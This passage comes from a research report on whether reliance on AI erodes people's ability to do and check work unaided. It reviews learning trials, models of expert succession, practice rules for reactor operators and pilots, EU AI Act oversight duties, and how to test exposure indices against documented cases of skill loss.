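The 12 people who asked for explanations averaged about 69 percent, roughly what people scored without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Each style had only two to seven people, so the ranking of styles within each half means little. People chose their own style, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

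The two who scored 86 percent had the AI write their code, just like the four who scored 39 percent. The difference was in the questions they asked afterwards. Someone who counted only how much code the AI wrote would have put all six in the same group.

The assistant in this trial was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, because people using them don't have to work out what to ask and so do even less of the thinking.

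Beginners may protect their learning by choosing carefully what to delegate. Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil, who said they mostly use AI where they can check the result. One uses it only for things she already knows how to do. A beginner who followed her rule would still do unfamiliar work by hand and learn from it. But 16 of the 25 AI users whom Shen and Tamkin recorded had the assistant generate code for a library none of them knew. They worked under time pressure and with instructions to use the AI, as many junior employees do.

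### Giving up sooner

AI can also affect how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

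| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the trial with a pretest.

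The 17-point gap in the trial without a pretest is probably larger than the true effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so more people who were weak at fractions stayed in the AI group. The trial with a pretest avoids this problem, and its gap is 6 points.

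These adults had learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that. More likely, they had practised less during the session or were less willing to make an effort. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who had asked for hints and 77 percent for the control group. This first group had done about as well as the others on the pretest, but again participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

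Participants were tested immediately after they lost access to the AI, so we don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Even a short-lived effect could matter for an engineer who has to take over when an agent fails mid-task. Finding a hidden bug takes persistence, and a reviewer who gives up quickly will miss errors that she has the skill to find.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar gap for logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. This is weaker evidence because people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more likely to ask for help.

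### When AI helps people learn

Other trials have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI. All then immediately took a test without AI. The control group answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. This gain of 0.28 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 61st percentile.

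A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, although the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the first-day gain may reflect cheating, because students with AI access broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes found no cheating in the later session.

Judging by the students' chat logs, AI may have helped because most of those who used it worked with it, typically by asking it to explain concepts. Their advantage largely persisted. Only 9 percent of AI users had it do the work for them. Their essays were much better than the control group's on the first day, but that advantage was gone a week later, without AI. This group is too small to show whether its members learned less than students without AI.

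Contractor and Reyes also collected 14 other studies of AI and learning, which found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, so AI doesn't generally stop people from learning. But the average may overstate the benefit of everyday chatbots, because many of these studies tested specially designed tutors, and Fan cites a meta-analysis in mathematics education that found signs of publication bias. Six experiments steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool, for example by withholding answers. Four of them found higher test scores when learners had to do more of the thinking.

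Differences in how long people spend on a task may explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students with and without AI spent almost the same time on the assignment, and those with AI used some of the time they saved on writing to read and search for information. At work, a junior engineer who finishes a repair in 20 minutes instead of two hours will probably get another repair to do. Fan describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their results fell on supervised tests of what they remembered and rose on unsupervised ones.

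AI can also check a learner's work while the learner does the practice. Fan cites a trial of 968 people in which participants practised communicating with empathy while AI evaluated their attempts and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most of the skills measured. An engineer could learn the same way by writing each fix herself and having AI criticize it, but she would lose most of the time that AI saves.

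### Elite programmers over several years

Most of these trials lasted less than a day. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Some also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for traces it might leave in practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Among users not on the elite rosters, those who showed this pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release improved more slowly. Users whose pattern was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Among users on the rosters, the link was smaller and could be due to chance.

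At one of the elite contests, the link was reversed. Among people who had taken up competitive programming in the AI era, those whose practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher. Yao suggests that people who use AI to practise better get through the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, while those who use it to avoid practising are eliminated.

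This explanation is consistent with the trials, where results varied with how participants used AI, but the study can't confirm it. A programmer who tests code thoroughly before submitting it would leave much the same traces as an AI user. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so the ratings may partly reflect help from AI. Even if the estimate is accurate, learning slowed by only 6 percent.

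### Learning on the job

The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from customer support. Yao describes a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of a call centre that gave its staff an AI assistant. The assistant raised productivity most among new and less skilled workers. During outages, workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they got it. They seem to have learned something from the AI, although ordinary job experience could account for part of the gain.

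This result covers everyone who had used the assistant, and new staff may have kept more or less than the rest. It also concerns speed, and a worker who has picked up good standard replies will answer faster whether or not she would notice a wrong one.

Patent lawyers had more mixed results. In a three-month experiment by Autor and others, cited by Yao and by Contractor and Reyes, AI improved the documents that lawyers drafted with it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI were more likely than other juniors to score either well or poorly. The researchers think that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. A law firm that looked only at the average would miss the juniors who were falling behind.

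### Which studies tested people on finding errors

A missed error depends on checking skill, but most of these studies tested whether people could do the task themselves.

| Study | What people did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Solved maths problems | After practice with AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Found errors in code, read code and answered questions about concepts | Right after the coding tasks |
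| Liu and colleagues | Solved fractions or answered reading questions | As soon as the AI disappeared |
| Contractor and Reyes | Answered factual and conceptual questions, wrote an essay | The same day and a week later |
| Yao | Competed in programming contests | Over several years |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Handled customer chats | During AI outages |

Only Shen and Tamkin tested error-finding directly. Their study had 52 participants and no follow-up, and they don't report hit and false-alarm rates for the quiz. The other results are still relevant because people usually need some ability to do a task in order to check it. But people can have one ability without the other. For example, a student who has read a hundred AI solutions might become good at spotting bad ones without being able to write a correct solution.

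Exposure indices can't easily predict how AI will affect beginners' learning, since the trials show that the same AI can teach one beginner and do the work for another. An index of observed exposure has a slight advantage because it gives more weight to automated use, which was associated with less durable learning in Contractor and Reyes's trial. But the usage records behind such an index don't include later tests of the users. Fan found no study that links, on any meaningful scale, people's use of a general-purpose assistant to their own later performance without it. Fan adds that the records mostly come from skilled workers using what they already know, while the trials mostly study learners.

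### From fewer beginners to fewer experts

Learners eventually replace the experts, so a workforce can lose its checking skill even if no individual forgets anything. Gan models the number of senior people able to judge the work:

seniors next year = seniors now × (1 − exit rate) + beginners hired *L* years earlier × share who become senior

*L* is the time a beginner takes to become senior. The number of seniors starts to fall *L* years after a cut in hiring, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a new level. At Gan's illustrative exit rate of 3.3 percent a year, the gap between the current number and the new level halves about every 21 years (ln 2 / −ln 0.967 ≈ 20.7).

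Suppose an industry has 100 senior engineers, beginners take ten years to become senior, and firms permanently halve their hiring of beginners. The number of seniors will eventually fall to 50. The table shows how long this takes at Gan's exit rate and at a higher one, assuming that hiring before the cut was just high enough to keep the number at 100.

| Years after hiring halves | Seniors, 3.3% leave each year | Seniors, 10% leave each year |
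|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 92 | 80 |
| 20 | 86 | 67 |
| 31 | 75 | 55 |
| 52 | 62 | 51 |

The 21-year figure therefore depends only on the assumed exit rate, not on how capable AI is. At an exit rate of 10 percent, the gap halves in less than seven years. In a field where people retire early or change careers often, the shortage would grow much faster once it began.

How long the cut lasts matters just as much. If hiring halves for only three years and then recovers, the industry in this example loses at most about 5 of its 100 seniors at the lower exit rate. A short slump in hiring would hurt the graduates it affects but barely reduce the number of people able to check work.

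In Gan's model, each senior can also become less skilled through lack of practice. If the number of seniors fell by 25 percent and those who remained were 20 percent less skilled, the total capacity to judge work would fall by 40 percent (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). A long slump in hiring would reduce the number of seniors whatever its cause. To show that lost practice also reduces capacity, researchers would have to find that new seniors are individually worse at judging work than earlier seniors were.

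### The missing junior loop

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the same danger the "missing junior loop". In their theory, people build expertise by working through the difficulties of routine tasks, so automating entry-level work takes away the training that would produce people able to verify what AI does. They add that experts also weaken their own position by turning their knowledge into training data for AI. On this account, fewer people will be able to check AI output as the amount that needs checking grows.

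Catalini and colleagues' claim that automating entry-level work "destroys our capacity to build future verifiers" is stronger than the evidence from learners supports, because many people in the trials learned as much with AI as without it, or more. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-driven practice exercises to shorten the time it takes to master a skill. If they are right, *L* would fall, and beginners, though fewer, could become experts sooner.

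Training can fail to produce experts even when the trainees are still there, and a hospital would not detect this by counting them. Yao cites Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, an older technology that put the expert surgeon in control at a console and left trainees with little to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to learn.

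### Who learns from whom

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes the danger that beginners will learn from worse teachers. In its two-generation model, novices work alongside an expert, pick up knowledge that nobody can fully write down, and reach their mentor's level of skill. Automation means each expert needs fewer novices. The novices whom the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone.

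Suppose 12 novices work for two experts with skills of 10 and 6, six for each, and every novice eventually matches their expert's skill. The next generation's average skill will be 8. If automation means each expert needs only four novices, the other four go to an expert with a skill of 4. The next generation's average then falls to about 6.7, even though everyone still has a job and as much hands-on practice as before.

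The novices would gain from staying with the best expert, but they have no good way to pay for it because they can't borrow against skills they don't yet have and their wages can't fall below zero. They can only offer their labour, which automation has made less valuable. Automation can also increase the number of places with the best experts, if it saves them so much supervision time that they take on more novices in total. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of these places better than a gain, but calls this evidence preliminary.

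In Gan's model the trouble starts with a fall in the number of beginners, but in Ide's it can start without one, so employment figures may not give warning of it. A subsidy for junior jobs would help in Gan's model but might achieve little in Ide's if the new jobs were with weak mentors. Ide notes that the available data don't yet track where affected juniors go next, although there are anecdotal reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

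### Why the loss can't appear in the data yet

If it takes ten years to become a senior engineer, the beginners firms didn't hire in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, won't be missing from the senior ranks until 2033. Gan says the predicted fall in the number and skill of senior engineers can't be tested with data that end in 2025. There is no shortage of senior staff today, but it is too early for their number to confirm the theory or count against it.

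Employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen, as these theories predict for this stage, but remote work or a weak market for graduates may have caused much of the fall. Hiring may also recover, or the beginners who weren't hired may learn the same skills at firms that the data don't cover. If AI comes to do most of the checking reliably, fewer experts may be enough. The fall is still a reason to study more closely how beginners in those jobs are learning.

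Employers can do that without waiting until 2033. They could have third-year juniors judge faulty and sound fixes without AI, then compare their results with those of third-year juniors from before AI arrived. But few employers are likely to have tested those earlier juniors, and it is too late to do so now because they have several more years of experience. An employer without old test results would have to create its own comparison, for example by randomly assigning some new hires to do more of their work by hand.

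## Rules and work designs that keep checking skill in use

Employers and regulators can decide how much work people still do without AI, and exposure scores don't record that decision. Suppose two teams of engineers have the same job title, exposure score and automated checker, and each can catch half the faulty fixes without the checker. One team keeps repairing enough faults by hand to replace the skill it loses, and the other stops making repairs by hand. At the loss rate in Gan and Gan's simulation, after ten periods the first team would still catch 50 percent without the checker, while the second would catch about 22 percent.

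Two occupations with the same score can also differ in this way, because some jobs have a practice floor, a rule setting the minimum unaided work a person must do to stay qualified. Nuclear power and aviation have the clearest examples, although their rules count time on the job or landings rather than strictly unaided work. An index built from O\*NET's lists of what operators and pilots do would give the same score if regulators abolished these rules.

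### Reactor operators

eCFR's *Conditions of licenses*, the US regulation as it stood in July 2026, requires a licensed operator at a nuclear power plant to "actively perform the functions" of the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 percent of a full-time quarter. An operator who falls short can't simply return to the controls. She must first complete at least 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, in the position she will fill, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts. The plant then has to certify this and confirm that her qualifications are current. At reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, the minimum is only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

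A quiet shift spent watching the plant run itself counts as much towards this minimum as a shift spent handling a fault. Other rules partly make up for that. Under eCFR's requalification section, operators must also pass a written examination and an annual operating test, and the standard training programme has them practise whichever of 27 listed operations and failures apply to their plant. Twelve of the 27 are on a yearly cycle, including manual control of the feedwater, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The rest are on a two-year cycle, including the failure of an automatic control system and of the instruments that monitor the reactor. Operators can use a simulator to practise whatever they don't do at the plant. The regulator may also approve a programme that a plant designs from its own analysis of the job.

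The simulator has to respond as the real plant would. Plants must keep testing it for as long as they use it and correct any differences they find. An employer who runs outage drills for software engineers would similarly need to keep checking and updating them, since engineers who practice on last year's system learn to find faults that the current one may not have.

Gan and Gan suggest that organizations which check AI output could borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people need to catch rather than on hours. This seems right, because seven shifts a quarter could be plenty for one skill and far too few for another.

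A minimum practice requirement also limits how many people an organization can keep qualified. One control-room position, staffed around the clock, provides about 273 eight-hour shifts a quarter, enough for 39 operators to work seven each. The limit would be much lower for on-call engineers. If each had to repair five real faults a quarter by hand and the service broke 30 times, only six could qualify. If the service broke less often, even fewer could qualify, and the others would have to practise on simulated faults.

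The reactor rules may soon change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a presentation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists the operator rules among those the commission is revising. According to gHale's summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), the commission's September proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The summary doesn't mention the shift minimum. The final rule is expected on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

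### Airline pilots and the hours nobody counted

US airline pilots face a much lighter minimum requirement. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* bars anyone from serving as a required pilot without at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days. Landings in an approved simulator count, but the crew can't use its repositioning feature to return to the start of an approach. A pilot who misses the minimum must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must use instrument guidance down to the lowest limit authorized for the airline. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient and can require extra manoeuvres before doing so.

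The airline rule doesn't specify how much of this the pilot must fly by hand. eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, which covers commuter and charter flights, requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the takeoffs and landings as the "sole manipulator of the flight controls". Both rules count takeoffs and landings, but the Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA simulator had the most trouble navigating and diagnosing faults. A pilot could meet either minimum for years without practising those skills.

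In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, urged airlines to include manual flight in both training and ordinary operations. A joint working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year. According to Gan and Gan, a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The audit also found that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually.

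So three years after the FAA issued its advice, it could not tell how far pilots were following it. The finding is ten years old, and the FAA may have better data now. But aviation is among the most closely regulated industries, so public statistics may be an even weaker basis for predicting lost skill elsewhere. An employer whose staff use AI through company accounts should find it easier to count how often they practice without it, because its own records can show which fixes people wrote or checked without AI.

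### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has no practice floor, but it does require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarize effective oversight as spotting anomalies, interpreting the output, staying alert to automation bias, and being able to intervene or override the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

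Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they are competent to work when an automated component is down. Suppose a hospital puts an experienced radiologist in charge of a high-risk system that reads scans, and for the next five years she reads none without it. If she can no longer spot a tumour the system misses, the hospital arguably no longer meets Article 26, because she lacks the necessary competence. But the Act doesn't require her to read a certain number of scans unaided or to take a test that would reveal the problem, and her certificates and job title wouldn't reveal it either.

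Employers and regulators have some time to fill this gap. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A hospital could use the delay to test its radiologists without AI before they come to rely on it, since their original skill could no longer be measured after a few years of heavy use.

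### Unaided sessions and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to arrange work so that overseers stay attentive and keep their skills. Their position paper does not report a trial, and the evidence for individual designs varies a lot.

The most direct design is to have people regularly do the task without AI, either in set exercises or by alternating between aided and unaided work in their normal jobs. The studies of pilots support this indirectly, since recent practice predicted performance better than long experience did. Doctors at the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy centres worked both with and without AI, which came close to an unplanned test of rotation, but the Polish and Japanese results disagreed. None of these studies randomly assigned some professionals to regular unaided sessions and others to none, so they can't show how many sessions are enough.

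An employer can also plant known errors in AI output and see whether reviewers catch them. A reviewer who misses several could get a break, a different task or more training. Gan and Gan compare this to the simulated failures in reactor training and to software testing, where engineers plant faults to see whether their tests find them. These are established ways to measure detection, but that doesn't show planted errors keep a reviewer's skill from fading.

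Measurement alone can take a long time. If an engineer reviews 50 fixes a week and one contains a planted fault, she will need nearly two years to review the 100 faulty cases in Gan and Gan's example test. A team of ten would need only ten weeks, but the result would describe the team rather than any one engineer. The test also covers only the kinds of error the employer thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to the measure. An engineer who knows some faults are planted might learn to recognize those without getting better at finding real ones.

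### Simulation and judging first

The evidence for simulation is stronger, though it concerns how well people acquire a skill rather than how long they keep it alongside AI. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education by McGaghie and others, in which simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that employers have to assess, task by task, whether designed exercises reproduce the range of cases that people meet in routine work. The 747 pilots' results suggested that airline refresher training may not reproduce that range.

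Another design has the person record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An underwriter, for instance, would assess an application and write down a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. A software reviewer could likewise judge a fix before seeing an automated checker's result. A less strict version lets people choose when to see the AI's output, or whether to see it at all.

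Judging first could help with both automation bias and lost practice, because the underwriter has to do the full assessment herself each time. It would also produce a record of her unaided decisions, which her employer could later compare with the outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so few people may use the design if it is optional. Even if it stops people from following bad advice today, it may not preserve their skill for years, and finding out would take a much longer study.

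Tomašev and colleagues propose building practice into the software that assigns work. It would occasionally give people tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, purely to maintain their skills. For junior staff, it would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that, with AI support that shrinks as they improve. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work. They also suggest that experts explain their judgements in detail or write down in advance how a decision might fail. They report no test of these proposals. The closest evidence is the school trial of a tutor that gave hints, but those pupils were learning mathematics rather than maintaining a skill they already had.

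### What unaided practice costs

Unaided work gives up some of AI's speed and volume, and requiring a fixed minimum of it adds proportionally more time as AI improves. In an earlier example, a repair took the on-call engineer 60 minutes by hand and 25 minutes with AI. Suppose her team makes 100 repairs and has to do ten of them by hand. The table shows how the added time changes if a better AI cuts her part in each AI-assisted repair to five minutes.

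| Human time per repair with AI | All 100 with AI | Ten by hand, 90 with AI | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 41.7 hours | 47.5 hours | 14% |
| 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 17.5 hours | 110% |

The same ten repairs add modestly to the team's workload in the first row and more than double it in the second. A manager who sees the second row will be tempted to drop the practice, especially if the AI rarely fails. The comparison omits the harm that practised engineers could prevent in an outage, but that benefit is uncertain and may come years later, while the extra hours appear in this month's figures.

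The temptation is stronger when customers bear much of the harm. Gan and Gan simulate a rule that people must always be able to catch half of the errors. For an organization with a strong checker, the rule costs about 80 percent more if the organization bears only 30 percent of the harm than if it bears all of it. An organization that bears less of the harm would have kept less skill without the rule, so it has more to make up. Pay can add to the problem. An engineer whose bonus depends on the number of repairs loses money whenever she does one by hand, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage careful review.

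Competition makes it hard for one firm to maintain a minimum level of unaided practice on its own. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents in a competitive market to skip expensive safety checks to offer lower prices or faster service, and they call for mandatory checks on certain classes of task. The same reasoning applies to human practice. If one bank has its loan officers assess a tenth of applications unaided and its rivals don't, it will have higher costs and slower decisions, and the benefit won't be visible until an AI system fails. A rule for all banks would remove that disadvantage, but it would also burden those that can safely postpone loan decisions or have an independent backup. A regulator could reduce that burden by requiring banks to show that they can still catch bad loans when the AI is down, and letting them choose between practised staff, a second checker and a pause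 in lending.

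## Testing exposure scores against the documented cases

A regulator who wants proof that people can do their jobs unaided has to decide which occupations to examine first, and exposure scores are an obvious place to start. For a few occupations, we can already compare the scores with how people performed without automation.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) index covers all three occupations compared here. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) built the index by asking 1,640 Polish workers how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own field and having experts review a large sample of the answers. An AI model then used the results to give each task in the international classification of occupations a score from 0 to 1. Data entry clerks had the highest score, 0.70.

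Other scores are patchier. The website Singulariki combines the Eloundou scores with the ability index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Its *AI exposure across work* puts software developers at the 91st percentile of American occupations, and its *Physicians, All Other* puts a mixed group of doctors at the 44th. For pilots, AI Job Watch's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers* repeats Frey and Osborne's 18 percent risk of computerization. Anthropic's figure of 75 percent coverage by Claude is for computer programmers, a separate job title from software developers.

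| Occupation | Gmyrek and colleagues (ILO) | Other published scores | Result without automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterologists | 0.27, "Not Exposed" (all medical specialists) | 44th percentile (Physicians, All Other) | Polish doctors' detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%; no clear fall in Japan or Norway |
| Airline pilots | 0.27, "Not Exposed" | 18% (Frey and Osborne) | Good control by hand, but 15 of 16 made a significant navigation error |
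| Software developers | 0.53, third of four exposure levels | 91st percentile; 75% for programmers | People who learned a new library with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 |

The ILO index at first appears to predict the documented cases poorly. It puts doctors and pilots in its lowest exposure class, yet they are the two groups of experienced professionals in which researchers measured weak or declining unaided performance.

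The doctors' scores are the least reliable in the table. The ILO has a single score for all medical specialists. In *Healthcare Practitioners and Technical Occupations*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lists cardiologists, dermatologists and neurologists separately, but not gastroenterologists, who therefore fall under "Physicians, All Other". According to O\*NET's *Physicians, All Other*, the database has no data for such catch-all titles, so the 44th percentile must come from other doctors' work or from some substitute.

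AI Job Watch gives pilots 81 out of 100 for exposure to generative AI, while the ILO classifies them as not exposed. Flying and endoscopy both combine mental and physical work, and Lund and colleagues report that language models' assessments differ most for such jobs.

### Why the scores and the results differ

The ILO index covers only generative AI and deliberately leaves out other kinds, such as image recognition in industry, so it doesn't cover polyp detectors or autopilots. Its low score for medical specialists may be accurate for chatbots without being useful to a hospital that is buying a polyp detector.

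The official American categories have a similar gap. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) combines five indices, including those by Eloundou, Felten and Anthropic. BLS warns that most of the five focus on language models, and that the capability scores assume AI no newer than mid-2023. The OECD measure suits these cases better because it rates AI's vision and robotics separately and shows that some occupations are more exposed to those than to language systems.

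Even an index that included image recognition might miss the polyp detector. The Eloundou rubric scores tasks by whether AI could halve the time they take, but a doctor using a polyp detector still has to steer the camera and watch the screen. Pilots also have to stay on duty while the autopilot flies. Both machines change what people attend to and practise at work, which a rubric based on time saved doesn't capture. *Who Counts as Exposed?* similarly cautions that a low score means AI has no clear way to halve the time, not that nobody uses AI for the task.

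Averaging can hide a task that people have completely handed over. Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, one scoring 1 and nine scoring 0.2. The average is 0.28, about the same as for medical specialists and pilots, even though AI could take over the task scoring 1 entirely.

Gmyrek and colleagues partly allow for this by also considering how much task scores vary within a job. Car, taxi and van drivers average only 0.28, but their task scores vary a lot (a standard deviation of 0.23), so they count as exposed. Telecommunications engineering technicians average 0.45 but vary little (0.04), so they count as minimally exposed. The invented job has a standard deviation of 0.24, so the ILO would probably class it with the taxi drivers. The actual standard deviations are 0.12 for medical specialists and 0.05 for pilots, which suggests that no single task stood out in either job, as you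 would expect from an index that considers only generative AI.

Software developers have high exposure scores, and people who used AI in the trial learned a new skill less well. This seems to support the indices, but the trial provides no evidence that experienced developers have become worse at finding bugs in code they already know how to write.

### What three cases can show

Three occupations are too few to establish or refute the claim that exposure predicts a loss of checking skill. They can be ranked in six orders, so an index that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six and exactly backwards one time in six.

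Adding a single case can also change the result. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after a decade of using an automated system work in an occupation that scores 0.51 on the ILO index, almost as high as software developers. Including them in the table makes the index look considerably better, although their system was conventional software and the index measures exposure to generative AI.

Researchers had particular reasons to study these occupations. Regulators were already worried about pilots' manual flying. The Polish colonoscopy centres had records of what their doctors found, which made a study fairly easy. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had an obvious reason to study programmers. None of these studies tested payroll clerks or loan officers, who score 0.61 and 0.60 on the ILO index. If researchers mostly study occupations where they expect skill loss, it will seem more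 common than it is, and the comparison will miss occupations that an index correctly leaves unflagged.

The scores for doctors and pilots didn't predict anything in advance either. The Polish results, from 2021 and 2022, and the pilot experiment, published in 2014, both came before the Eloundou and ILO scores. Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate came before the pilot experiment, but pilots had already been flying with automation for many years.

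### How to score a predictor

A fair test would record the exposure scores and define what counts as erosion before following many occupations. Suppose an index flags 30 of 100 occupations, and researchers follow all 100 for five years. They find that the ability to catch errors without AI has eroded in 20 occupations, 12 of which the index had flagged.

| | Skill eroded | Skill did not erode | Total |
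|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 62 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The index finds 60 percent of the cases (12 of 20), and 40 percent of its flags are correct (12 of 30). The base rate is 20 percent, so 30 occupations chosen at random would include about six where oversight erodes. The index therefore does twice as well as guessing, and a random draw would match or beat it only about twice in 1,000 tries.

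Overall accuracy would be a misleading measure. The index classifies 74 occupations correctly, flagging 12 and leaving 62 unflagged. Predicting that skill would never erode in any occupation would be correct for 80, but it would miss every case where it did.

A flag is less likely to be correct if erosion is rarer. Suppose skill eroded in only five of the 100 occupations, and the index still flagged 60 percent of those five and 22.5 percent of the other 95. It would flag about 24 occupations, and skill would have eroded in only three of them. Nobody knows the real base rate, so we can't yet say how much to trust a flag.

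The number of occupations matters too. If a test covers ten occupations and oversight erodes in two of them, three occupations picked at random would include at least one of the two 53 percent of the time. An index that flags three and catches one would therefore look respectable even if it did no better than chance.

Whether 40 percent correct is good enough depends on what employers must do after a flag. Eighteen false alarms may be acceptable for finding 12 problems if employers in flagged occupations only have to run a one-day test without AI, but they are harder to justify if employers have to require a minimum amount of practice that slows work for years. An index should also do better than simpler methods. A regulator might do just as well by asking workers which tasks they no longer do by hand.

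The BLS categories would be awkward to use in such a test. BLS converts each of its five indices into percentile ranks, takes medians, and sorts 831 occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". Because the ranks are relative, some occupations would be in the top group even if AI could do very little of anyone's work. The categories might show which occupations to check first, but not how many will have a problem.

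BLS says the categories are not forecasts of employment or adoption, and its employment projections differ widely within the top group. According to TechInformed, customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but BLS expects employment through 2035 to fall 5 percent for the representatives and grow nearly 4 percent for the developers.

### Testing the same people repeatedly

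Gan and Gan propose a study that would test directly whether an automated checker makes people lose skill by taking away practice. It would follow teams that do the same recurring task, such as reviewing software changes. Researchers would need to know the right answers independently, or plant known errors. Every team would eventually get the checker, but in random order, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge design. With three groups of teams, the schedule could look like this:

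| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No checker | Checker | Checker | Checker |
| B | No checker | No checker | Checker | Checker |
| C | No checker | No checker | No checker | Checker |

At the end of the third quarter, group A has used the checker for two quarters, group B for one and group C not at all. Comparing the groups then removes the effect of anything that affects all the teams at once, such as a busy season. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison.

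Researchers would test everyone before the rollout. Afterwards, they would record how much people rely on the checker, how much checking they do by hand and what training they get. Periodically, they would switch the checker off and test the same people on new cases. Gan and Gan suggest recording which producing and checking tasks people still do and what feedback they receive, since a job title shows neither.

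A regression on these records could estimate how fast skill fades and how much of it practice restores, by predicting each test score from the previous score and the recorded practice. Random error in the tests would make the share of skill that survives from one test to the next look too small, because a lucky score is usually followed by a lower one. Gan and Gan would correct for this by splitting each test into two independent halves and using one half to adjust for the error in the other.

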